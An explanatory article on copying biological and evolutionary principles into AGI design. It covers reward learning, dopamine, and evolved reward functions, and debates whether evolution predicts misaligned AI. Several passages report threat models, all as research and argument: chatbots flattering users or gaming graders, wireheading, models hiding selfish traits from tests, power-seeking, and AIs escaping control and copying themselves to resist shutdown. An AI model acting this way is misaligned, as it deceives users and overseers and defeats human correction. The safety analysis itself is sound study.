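# Biological and evolutionary principles for designing artificial general intelligence

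## What it means to copy a design from living things

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some researchers argue that its builders should copy features of living minds, above all the way evolution shaped reward, learning from others and social motives. They think this could make the machine more capable, since animals learn fast from little data in a changing world. They also think it could make the machine safer, because most people grow up caring about at least some other people, and an engineer who understood how that happens might be able to reproduce it. Other researchers doubt that imitation is necessary or wise.

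AI researchers have long borrowed ideas from biology. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces several of the main ideas in AI to particular findings about brains. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex led to the convolutional networks that computers use to recognise images. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that bears most directly on motives, grew out of experiments on how animals learn, and engineers and biologists still share most of its vocabulary.

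### Evolution and learning

Two processes, natural selection and learning, shaped the human mind. Natural selection works over generations, making gene variants more common when they help their carriers pass on copies of their genes, including through relatives. Biologists call success at this "genetic fitness". Learning works within one life, and its results are lost when the learner dies unless someone else has learned them. For example, a child in Lisbon inherits the capacity for language and learns Portuguese.

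Zador and colleagues describe the genome as a compact set of rules that specifies the brain's areas and the overall pattern of connections between them. Development and early experience then organise the rest. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, estimates in *Two subsystems* that more than 90% of the brain learns its content from scratch, while the small remainder, which is mostly inborn, supplies drives and rewards.

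### Reward, value, policy and world model

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions and plans lead to more reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explains it with the example of a rat finding its way through a maze to food. The reward is a number the rat receives at each moment, say 1 when it eats and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that turns events into that number. Genes set part of an animal's reward function, in the form of innate drives such as hunger.

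The rat's policy is how it acts in each situation, such as turning left at the second junction. The value of a place in the maze is the total reward the rat can expect from there onward, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones. An empty corridor therefore has a high value if it leads to the food. Some agents also have a world model, a representation of what leads to what, which lets them simulate a route without taking it.

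Learning values, and not just responding to reward, lets an animal judge a choice before its consequences arrive. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may see no effect on its reward until it reaches a dead end many steps later, after a dozen other choices. If it has learned a value for each place, it can notice immediately that it has moved somewhere worse.

An agent without a world model can still learn by storing a value for each action and adjusting it after every attempt, which is called model-free learning. A model-based learner uses its world model to predict the result of each action and chooses accordingly. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) illustrates the difference with the route home from work. Someone who hears that a road is closed can plan a new route immediately. A purely model-free learner would have to run into the closure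 first, because its stored values don't record how much each stretch of road contributed. Planning takes time and effort, so people who have just moved house sometimes take the turn to their old address while chatting to a friend.

Animals learn in both ways, and an experiment with rats separates the two. Experimenters train rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat that food and inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Finally, they offer the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food. Rats with only a few days of training press much less than before, while rats with long training keep pressing for food they no longer want. Drummond and Niv report that damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes even heavily trained rats press less after the illness, while damage to a region of the frontal cortex makes lightly trained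 rats keep pressing. That points to two partly separate circuits. A rat can also switch between them within a single sequence of actions. Balleine and colleagues taught hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. Once the rats were full, they still pressed the lever but pulled the chain far less.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes counts the distinction between model-based and model-free learning among the concepts that neuroscientists have borrowed from AI and that do little to explain brains. The distinction is still useful for thinking about machines. An agent that plans could work out in advance that it would get more reward by interfering with its own reward signal, a failure that researchers call wireheading, whereas a model-free learner would have to discover this by chance.

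### The reward prediction error

Model-free learning needs a signal that corrects the stored values. In the standard account this is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent got and the reward it expected. After each attempt the agent adds a fraction of the error to its expectation, and that fraction is the learning rate:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

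Suppose the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent at first expects no reward. On the fourth attempt, the agent receives no reward.

| Attempt | Expected | Received | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The error halves each time the reward comes, so learning slows. The rule also explains what psychologists call blocking. If a light already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a sound, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food produces no error to learn from.

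Most rewards come after a delay. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto therefore extended the rule so that it runs from moment to moment. Their version, the temporal difference error, is

error = reward now + γ × value of the next moment − value of this moment

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. A better outlook now counts as an error even before any reward arrives. Take γ = 1 and an animal that has learned that a light precedes juice worth 1. When the light comes on unannounced, the value jumps from 0 to 1, and the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice follows, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to come, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

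Dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine across much of the brain, follow this pattern closely. Schultz and colleagues reviewed recordings from single cells in monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on and got fruit juice for it. Before training, most of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days, the burst came at the light, and the juice produced no response. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have come. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

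A match between recordings and an equation does not establish that the brain learns from the signal, but later experiments came closer to showing that it does. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, single out a blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, who used pulses of light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats. The artificial burst made the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

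The basic finding is now among the most replicated in neuroscience, but some evidence conflicts with the theory around it. Dudhabhate and Costa list dopamine neurons whose activity looks nothing like a reward prediction error, and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference account substantially or to abandon it.

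Standard models leave the modeller to choose the learning rate, a practice that a recent experiment challenges. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice with a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed about 9. Both groups took about the same total time, so fitting ten times as many trials into that time did not speed up learning.

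The standard account has also gained support. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes work by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard on a circuit of just two cell types in mice. When the group stimulated cells in the striatum, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then, after a short delay, fell quiet. In effect, the circuit subtracts the previous moment from the present one. Untrained mice showed the same response, so this calculation seems to be inborn. Vijay Namboodiri, a co-author of the study on trial spacing, told Mesa that the result does not entirely rule out his rival theory, in which dopamine signals whether a meaningful event has a recent cause.

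Whichever theory is correct, an error signal can only compare a reward with an expectation. Something else has to determine that juice is worth having. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain does this.

### Function and mechanism

There are two correct explanations for why people like sugar. The first is that sweet foods were a good source of energy for human ancestors, who often went short of it, so those who liked sweetness tended to leave more descendants. Biologists call this the trait's evolutionary function. The second explanation is the mechanism, in which sugar binds to receptors on the tongue, which send signals that the brain treats as rewarding. Function and mechanism usually go together. Cats, for example, live on meat, and they lack a working sweet receptor and take no interest in sugar.

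A biological mechanism can operate without serving the function it evolved for, as it does when someone has a diet drink. Artificial sweeteners activate the same taste receptors as sugar and supply almost no energy, but people still enjoy them. Sensors in the gut do respond to sugar itself, so the body distinguishes the two to some extent, but people enjoy the taste before those sensors respond. This matters to a designer because only the mechanism can be built into a machine. An engineer can't install the instruction to seek whatever helped one's ancestors, only a detector and a reward that follows when the detector fires, and other things may also set the detector off.

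### How developers train language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities in an unusual order. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a separate report with the same title, mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback. As of 2026, developers also rely heavily on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests.

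An animal has hunger and pain from birth, and it learns about the world while trying to get some things and avoid others. A language model absorbs most of its knowledge from text written by others, before it receives any reward. Fellous and colleagues point out that animals learn over seconds, hours and years, whereas a language model has only a long, expensive pretraining and then fast use, which doesn't change the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They leave out the reinforcement stage, but that also normally ends before release. Zador and colleagues regard longer context windows and document retrieval as workarounds for the resulting lack of lasting memory. They acknowledge that models with this limitation still write working software and solve open problems in mathematics. An animal's way of learning is therefore not the only route to high ability.

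### Method, motives or process

Copying a living mind can mean at least three different projects. The most familiar, which engineers have pursued for decades, is to copy the brain's learning method, the rules by which experience changes the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa note that temporal difference learning has produced programs that play backgammon and chess at master level. These programs use a learning rule that rats also use, but they have no hunger, fear or sympathy.

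Copying the motives means giving a machine a reward function that resembles a human's or some other animal's. Byrnes argues in *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety* that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. On his view, all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. Programmers who built such a system would have to choose the reward function to put in their code. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the same distinction between a learning machine, which "can learn almost anything", and the inborn part of the brain that determines what it has to learn. Rajagopal (2023), in *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, also treats the algorithm and the reward function as separate questions when she asks what AGI could take from animals.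 If they are separate, a machine could learn as well as a person without sharing any human desires.

The remaining approach is to copy the process of evolution itself, by running something like it on a computer and letting learning methods and motives emerge. Zador and colleagues propose a modest version, a search for compact sets of rules that would give a network a structured starting point instead of random weights. A full rerun would be a risky way to get good motives, because the designers would discover what motives they had bred only afterward. Evolution produced human sympathy, but it also produced cuckoos, whose chicks push the host's eggs out of the nest.

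The main subjects here are motives and social learning, which means learning from other agents by watching them, copying them or being taught by them. Learning methods matter where they affect what an agent ends up wanting. The emphasis is on failures to expect in the first systems, which people will build before they understand those systems' motives well. The central failure is reward hijacking, in which something triggers a reward without providing the benefit that the reward evolved or was designed to track. Others are the runaway pursuit of one goal, cheating that agents copy from each other, and sympathy for the wrong things.

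## How evolution sets rewards, and why desires differ from genetic fitness

A reward prediction error can teach a rat the way to food only if the rat already finds food rewarding. Natural selection made food rewarding by favouring genes that build reward circuits. Genes can also specify some actions directly, without using reward. A young spider spins a good web without practice, and squirrels bury nuts before they have lived through a winter. An inborn action is useful when the same action suits every generation.

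Much of what an animal needs to know changes too fast for evolution to encode it in genes. Food may be to the left of the burrow one year and to the right the next. The genome also lacks room for all this information. In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, Doya and Taniguchi (2019) put the number of human genes at about 30,000 (later counts are nearer 20,000), far below the number of neurons, and conclude that the environment supplies most of the information in a brain. But in every generation, food restores energy and wounds are dangerous. Genes can therefore build detectors for sweetness and tissue damage, connect them to reward and pain, and leave the animal to learn what triggers them.

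Fitness gives feedback too late for an animal to learn from. David Ackley, a computer scientist who studied learning and evolution, told Kevin Kelly for the book *Out of Control* that he had looked for the least informative teacher possible and concluded that it was death. An animal's senses supply far more information during its life, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Heat on the skin, for example, indicates only temperature, and an evolved circuit has to mark it as bad.

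### Inherited evaluations and learned actions

In 1991 Ackley and his colleague Michael Littman built this arrangement in a simulated world, as Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was. The agent inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The action network took in the same situation and chose one of four moves. The agent inherited only this network's starting weights, which then changed with experience.

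After each move, the agent compared its evaluation of the new situation with its evaluation of the previous one and used the difference as its learning signal; the environment supplied no rewards. For example, if an agent rates a square next to food at 0.6 and a square further away at 0.4, stepping closer produces a signal of +0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to make that move again. An agent that inherited a high rating for predators would learn to run towards them just as efficiently.

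Ackley and Littman did not score the agents either. An agent that ate enough could reproduce, with some mutation, and one that starved or met a predator died. Over many generations, the evaluations that survived were those that had led agents to learn useful behavior.

The two researchers measured how long populations lasted before dying out when they both evolved and learned, only learned, or only evolved. Populations that did both lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. By this measure, most of the advantage came from learning, and evolving the evaluations added a little more.

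The genes also changed unexpectedly during the longer runs. In early generations, nearly all agents shared the genes for rating food highly, while the genes for their starting actions varied. Later, the starting actions became uniform and the ratings began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this to mean that selection at first preserved the high rating because agents needed it to learn to approach food, and that the rating no longer mattered much once agents were born approaching it. Biologists call this replacement of a learned trait by an inborn one the Baldwin effect.

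An even simpler model by Hinton and Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, shows how learning can guide evolution in this way. A network has 20 connections, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations of settings works. Each gene fixes a connection as on or off, or leaves it open, and the network gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones during its lifetime. Without learning, a network with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor networks that are partly correct. But if a network can learn and has 10 connections fixed correctly and 10 left open, it has about a 62% chance of finding the working combination. In the experiments, evolution found networks with all 20 connections correctly fixed only when the networks could learn.

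### The optimal reward problem

Ackley and Littman let good evaluations emerge. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked directly which reward function evolution should produce for a given learner. They distinguish the reward function, which the agent learns from, and the fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life and which the agent never sees. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

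r* = the reward function r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the complete history of one life, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and the average runs over all the environments into which the agent might be born. To estimate this average for one reward function, an experimenter places learners that use it in randomly chosen environments, records the fitness of each life, and averages the results over many lives. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with another reward function.

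The main example is an agent that gets hungry and thirsty. It lives on a six-by-six grid, with barriers that divide it into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but which corners these are varies between environments. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one time step and raises its fitness by one. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

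The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The table compares the best reward function with one that rewards only fitness.

| State of the agent | Best reward | Simple fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |
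| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent is hungry almost all the time, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty, which gives it a reason to drink for its own sake. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

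Rewarding something other than fitness can produce more fitness because an animal has only one limited lifetime in which to learn. Suppose food and water are in opposite corners, at least ten moves apart. An agent that drinks and walks straight to the food has at most about a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of arriving before thirst returns. If only eating is rewarded, most visits to the water lead to no reward, and the agent needs many lucky trips to discover that drinking helps. With a small reward for ending thirst, it learns this immediately. Given unlimited time, the agent could learn the route from the fitness-based reward alone.

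Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because the search for the optimum includes the fitness-based reward and would return it if nothing else did better. This is why selection can favour a desire for something that contributes to fitness only indirectly.

In another of their experiments, food is in closed boxes and escapes unless the agent eats it just after opening one. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain any fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box slightly rewarding. Agents with that reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they already knew where to go and what to do.

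In both experiments, the reward function evolves over generations and captures what is the same in every environment, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating. Each individual then learns values that capture what differs, such as which corner has the water. The reward function keeps rewarding the same behavior even when the facts behind it change. In a world without food, the thirsty agent would still walk to the water and drink, although drinking would do nothing for its fitness. Similarly, a person can enjoy the sweetness of a diet drink although it provides almost no energy.

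Singh and his co-authors could search exhaustively because their worlds were tiny and they had fixed the fitness function in advance. In nature, the fitness function isn't fixed. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do. The best reward function therefore changes with the population, and there is no clear point at which evolution would finish adjusting it.

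Robots called Cyber Rodents could see battery packs and one another, recharge themselves, and exchange "genes" by infrared, including the weights of their reward functions. Their designers evolved colonies in simulation for 40 generations, giving robots with fuller batteries a better chance of passing on their genes. Doya and Taniguchi report that the colonies evolved separate rewards for the sight of a battery and the sight of another robot. In some colonies, foragers that mated only when fully charged coexisted stably with trackers that kept seeking mates even when their batteries were low. So the same selection process can produce more than one set of motives in a population, and a designer who evolved an AGI's rewards might get different motives each time.

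### Genes and brains, people and machines

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares the relation between genes and brains to that between people and a superintelligent AI. Genes are slow and cannot perceive or plan, yet they build brains that can. If a brain steers its owner away from surviving and reproducing, the genes that built it disappear. Miller suggests that people who build machines far more capable than themselves will face a similar difficulty. The comparison treats genes as if they had interests, which is a common shorthand among biologists.

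Animals want food, safety, mates and the company of their young rather than fitness itself. These wants often conflict, as when a gazelle wants to graze where lions are watching. Miller doubts the common explanation that brains lack the computing power to pursue fitness directly, since even a honeybee has about a million neurons, and offers five other explanations.

The cues that predict future fitness are too unreliable to learn from. An animal choosing a mate cannot observe its grandchildren, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. A general drive for fitness would also develop and learn too slowly to help an animal that has to feed and escape predators early in life. Mutations and accidents of development could easily disrupt it, and other animals could manipulate it for their own benefit. The animal could also hijack its own drive by finding ways to feel successful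 without leaving more descendants.

Unreliable cues and slow learning are the strongest explanations, and they fit the hungry-thirsty experiment, where the fitness-based reward failed because it provided too little feedback, too late. Manipulation and hijacking seem to be weaker explanations, because specific drives are vulnerable to them too. Some male insects court females with wrapped gifts that contain no food, which works because the female responds to the gift and not to its effect on her offspring. An animal that understood reproduction might be harder to fool. Humans do understand it, but they came to understand it long after their drives evolved.

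Miller draws two lessons for AI. The first is to distrust any single master goal, since evolution seems never to have made one work. The second is that evolution found workable rewards only through many failures, and people may not get many attempts with a powerful AI. The animals alive today descend from the few whose rewards worked well enough, while an immense number of others died out. Steven Byrnes, who is searching for reward functions that would make an AGI safe, replies that evolution solves every problem through vast numbers of failures, even problems an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard it is to design a good reward function. Byrnes agrees, however, that there may be no shortcut to one.

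### The argument from evolution to misaligned machines

Some AI safety researchers go further and argue from the human case that a capable AI will probably be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue something other than what its developers intended. They reason that selection optimised humans for genetic fitness, that humans came to want other things, and that training an AI resembles selection. The evidence they usually cite is contraception and artificial sweeteners. People know that sex leads to children, and many use that knowledge to have sex without having children.

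Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known recent form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, first illustrates the argument with squirrels. A squirrel would need to understand winter, food and mating to store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any brain could plan this way, so selection produced a plain urge to hoard. Such urges can be crude. Beavers, for example, plug holes in response to the sound of running water and ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

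Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that genes could easily connect reward to the taste of sugar, but not to a concept of nutrition. Taste worked well as a proxy until people became clever enough to make food that tastes better than anything in nature but is bad for them. The supplement compares this with gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting each weight in the direction that improves the score. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces good behaviour at the time, whether or not the developer intended it. They see an early sign of this in chatbots that flatter their users, sometimes enough to feed a psychosis. They add that the training data fits "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" equally well. They expect a superintelligence with goals formed in this way to cause human extinction as a side effect.

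#### Did selection aim at fitness?

Critics have attacked each premise. The researcher Kaj Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of selection. Selection favours particular traits, such as thick fur in a cold climate or kidneys that save water in a dry one, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours a trait in a particular environment. On this view, selection favoured hunger, sexual desire and love of one's children, and people still have all of these, so there was no failure to pass on a goal of fitness.

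Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also object to treating evolution as optimisation, though they are writing about theories of learning, not this argument. Chance changes in gene frequency and periods of weak selection shape organisms too. Many organisms only have to be good enough to survive, and species often escape competition by finding a new way of life. If selection optimises so loosely, its failure to produce creatures that want fitness is weaker evidence about a procedure like gradient descent, which adjusts every weight towards a definite score. That doesn't make gradient descent safe, because fitting the score more closely includes fitting any mistakes in it.

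A defender can accept Sotala's description and keep most of the worry. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but the same desire led to fewer children once people had contraception. A developer who rewards helpful behaviour similarly relies on a link between the motive that training creates and the help people want. That link could break when the machine gains new options, whether or not anyone calls help the target.

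#### Did humans turn away from it?

The evidence that humans abandoned fitness is also mixed. More than eight billion people are alive, so our species has done very well by the number of gene copies. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Many people also want children for their own sake and use contraception to decide when to have them. Effective contraception is recent on an evolutionary timescale, so selection has had little time to respond to it. If a strong wish for children is partly heritable, it should become more common.

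Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many rich countries, where people could afford to raise more children than their ancestors did. Few people there regard this as a failure to achieve their real purpose. This is evidence that a process that selects for one result can produce an intelligent agent that understands the result and doesn't care about it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because humans are the only species that intelligent.

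#### Does training resemble selection?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticises the comparison between evolution and AI training. Selection acts on genomes. A genome specifies the learning process and reward circuitry, but not a person's adult values, which come from a lifetime of learning. Once a child is born, evolution cannot choose what the child experiences, correct a reward that went to the wrong behaviour, or intervene when a bad habit forms. It can only make slight changes to the circuitry of later generations. AI developers can intervene in all three ways because they choose the data and rewards and change the network directly.

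On Pope's view, training an AI therefore resembles the learning a person does in life, and evolution resembles the slower work of researchers who design training methods. In the sweetener example, on this view, a person who likes diet drinks drank something sweet, received a reward, and learned to want more. They did not learn to want nutrition among hunter-gatherers and then bring a faulty version of that desire to a supermarket. Their learning worked properly, and the fault was in a reward function that nobody could update.

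Even within one lifetime, however, people do not simply want whatever gives them the most reward. Many refuse to try heroin because they expect to enjoy it too much. Desire therefore differs from reward as well as from fitness, and Pope's preferred comparison leaves room for a similar gap between reward and desire in machines. Developers can also correct only the faults they notice, and the people checking a model for faults may give it good ratings when it flatters users.

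Pope's objection refutes the claim that training must repeat evolution's failure, but how reassuring it is depends on the kind of AI. A language model learns from human writing and gets a great deal of direct correction. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would learn on its own for a long time from a reward function in its code. Its programmers would be in a position closer to evolution's, because they would have to choose the rewards before knowing what the AGI would learn from them.

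#### Can a designer reach the right concepts?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that evolution could not make people want fitness. Each person learns concepts such as "descendant" or "nutrition" during life, and the brain cells that represent them differ from one person to the next. The genome is fixed at conception, so it cannot attach reward to those particular cells. It can attach reward only to things that inborn detectors recognise, such as sweetness.

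Yudkowsky and Soares explain taste similarly, but Turner's account suggests a different conclusion. If evolution failed to make humans desire fitness because it had no access to their learned concepts, a designer with better access might succeed. A language model has some concept of honesty before its developers reward it for honest answers. Training might strengthen that concept directly, which evolution could not do with the concept of fitness.

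The obstacle Turner describes can't be absolute, because people do care about things that no simple detector could pick out, such as their reputation among people they respect. Evolution must have produced some indirect link between inborn circuits and learned concepts. But even when a network has learned a concept, training is not guaranteed to form a goal around it. A model with a concept of honesty also has a concept of what sounds honest to the person grading it, and a reward based on grades could strengthen either. To tell which one was strengthened, developers need cases where the two lead to different behavior, or a way to read the model's goals from its internal workings.

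### Selection among AI systems

A separate worry is that selection will act on AI systems as a population, and that the more selfish ones will spread. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2023, and Boudry and Friederich answer it at length.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some attract more use than others, and developers copy successful features into new versions. Competition between companies and between countries would then reward those who hand more decisions to the most effective agents, even if those agents deceive people and seek power. In nature, altruism spreads only under special conditions, such as when it helps relatives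 or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would hold between humans and machines that surpass them at everything.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Selfishness is common among wild animals because nobody chooses which of them reproduce. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on selection being blind, which Lewontin's conditions do not require.

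AI can be compared with domesticated animals if domestication is defined by who controls reproduction, since developers decide which models to train, copy and withdraw. Developers can also change a design in large steps that they understand in advance, and borrow improvements from unrelated models, whereas animals inherit small variations from their parents. Domestication in this sense does not imply safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

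#### Competition and hidden traits

Competition might still push developers towards traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But these industries also had strict regulation, liability laws and customers who could recognise a disaster. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and can fail in so many ways. Whether competition makes AI safer depends on what buyers and regulators can detect and are willing to punish.

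AI systems are also hard to understand from the inside, so people selecting among them might in practice be selecting blindly. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders knew nothing about genes and still bred tame animals. They acknowledge that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Unlike a potato, however, an AI that understands how people select it might hide the traits they are trying to remove.

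Boudry and Friederich consider this objection circular, because a machine would already need selfish motives to hide them. They add that selection could produce the deception only if the deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

If developers discard AI models that look selfish in tests, the survivors will include models that are not selfish and models whose selfishness the tests don't detect. Which of these becomes more common depends on how good the tests are. Weeding had a similar effect on barnyard grass, which grows in rice fields. For centuries, farmers pulled up the plants they could tell apart from rice, and those they mistook for rice survived to set seed. Some forms of the grass now look remarkably like young rice, although the grass had no motive to deceive anyone. The comparison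 is imperfect because the grass reproduced without the farmers' help, whereas a model leaves successors only if someone chooses to build on it.

Boudry and Friederich also leave aside another way the same danger could arise. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it achieve the goal. It could therefore seek power without any past selection for selfishness. If their argument is correct, it removes one reason to expect selfish machines, but this one remains.

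They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and began to copy themselves, as computer viruses do, the copies would compete for computing power and money, and those that people found hardest to shut down would tend to remain. They call such an escape "going feral", after domestic animals that return to the wild. An advanced AI might instead plan its own successors. Selection would then no longer be blind, but the AI's preferences would replace the breeder's. Developers who let AI systems do more of the designing and choosing of new models are giving up part of the control that domestication depends on.

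## Inborn steering and lifetime learning in the brain

People care what a respected colleague thinks of them, but the genome could not have specified which brain cells would represent that colleague. Something must connect inborn reactions to concepts learned during life. Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism based on dividing the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that trains it.

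### The two subsystems

The distinction depends on whether a part of the brain learns from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes uses this phrase for a part whose signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and that becomes useful only by learning. He compares it to a new flash drive, which has nothing to read until someone writes to it. The hippocampus, which stores memories, is an example, because an animal can't benefit from recalling events until it has some to recall.

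The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, and the steering subsystem consists of the rest.

| Subsystem | Main parts | Approximate share of human brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Cortex (including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala) and striatum in a broad sense (including the nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala) | 80% |
| Learning | Cerebellum | 10% |
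| Steering | Hypothalamus, brainstem and some smaller structures, such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum | Under 10% |

On Byrnes's account, a brain that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because genes supply the cortex with its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the speed at which each area learns. The brain can also learn things that don't come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that can judge by instinct whether a song is good but isn't born knowing how to sing one. It would learn how by trial and error, and an observer would still be right to call the song innate.

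The steering subsystem controls some behaviour directly. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run, which is useful because a mouse that had to learn this might be killed first. The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses these signals to explain why a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status, even though their cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms.

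Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and taste has one centre in the cortex and another in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden regards this duplication as clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would copy it in an AGI. An expanding dark shape above a mouse is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cells will do so and connect them to an escape reaction. The mouse therefore needs an inborn detector elsewhere in the brain. It also needs the cortex to learn things for which evolution could not have supplied a detector, such as the smell of a particular tree.

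The scheme resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a rational neocortex sits on top of an emotional limbic system and a reptilian core. That theory was wrong about evolution, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes thinks both of his subsystems are at least that old. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, where flies learn associations, and to a separate region, the lateral horn. But the proportions have changed greatly. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans.

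### Do all motives come from the steering subsystem?

In Byrnes's view, a prisoner on hunger strike has an inborn drive to eat and a desire for freedom that grew out of other inborn drives, and the two compete. He rejects the intuitive idea that hunger comes from the primitive parts of the brain and a love of justice from the reasoning parts.

Byrnes gives several arguments in *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety*. One is that if MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start to fight for justice. Another is that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociable behaviour, as well as groups that control aggression. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's view that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A cortex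 that only predicted its sensory inputs would learn what is true, but that knowledge would not make it want anything.

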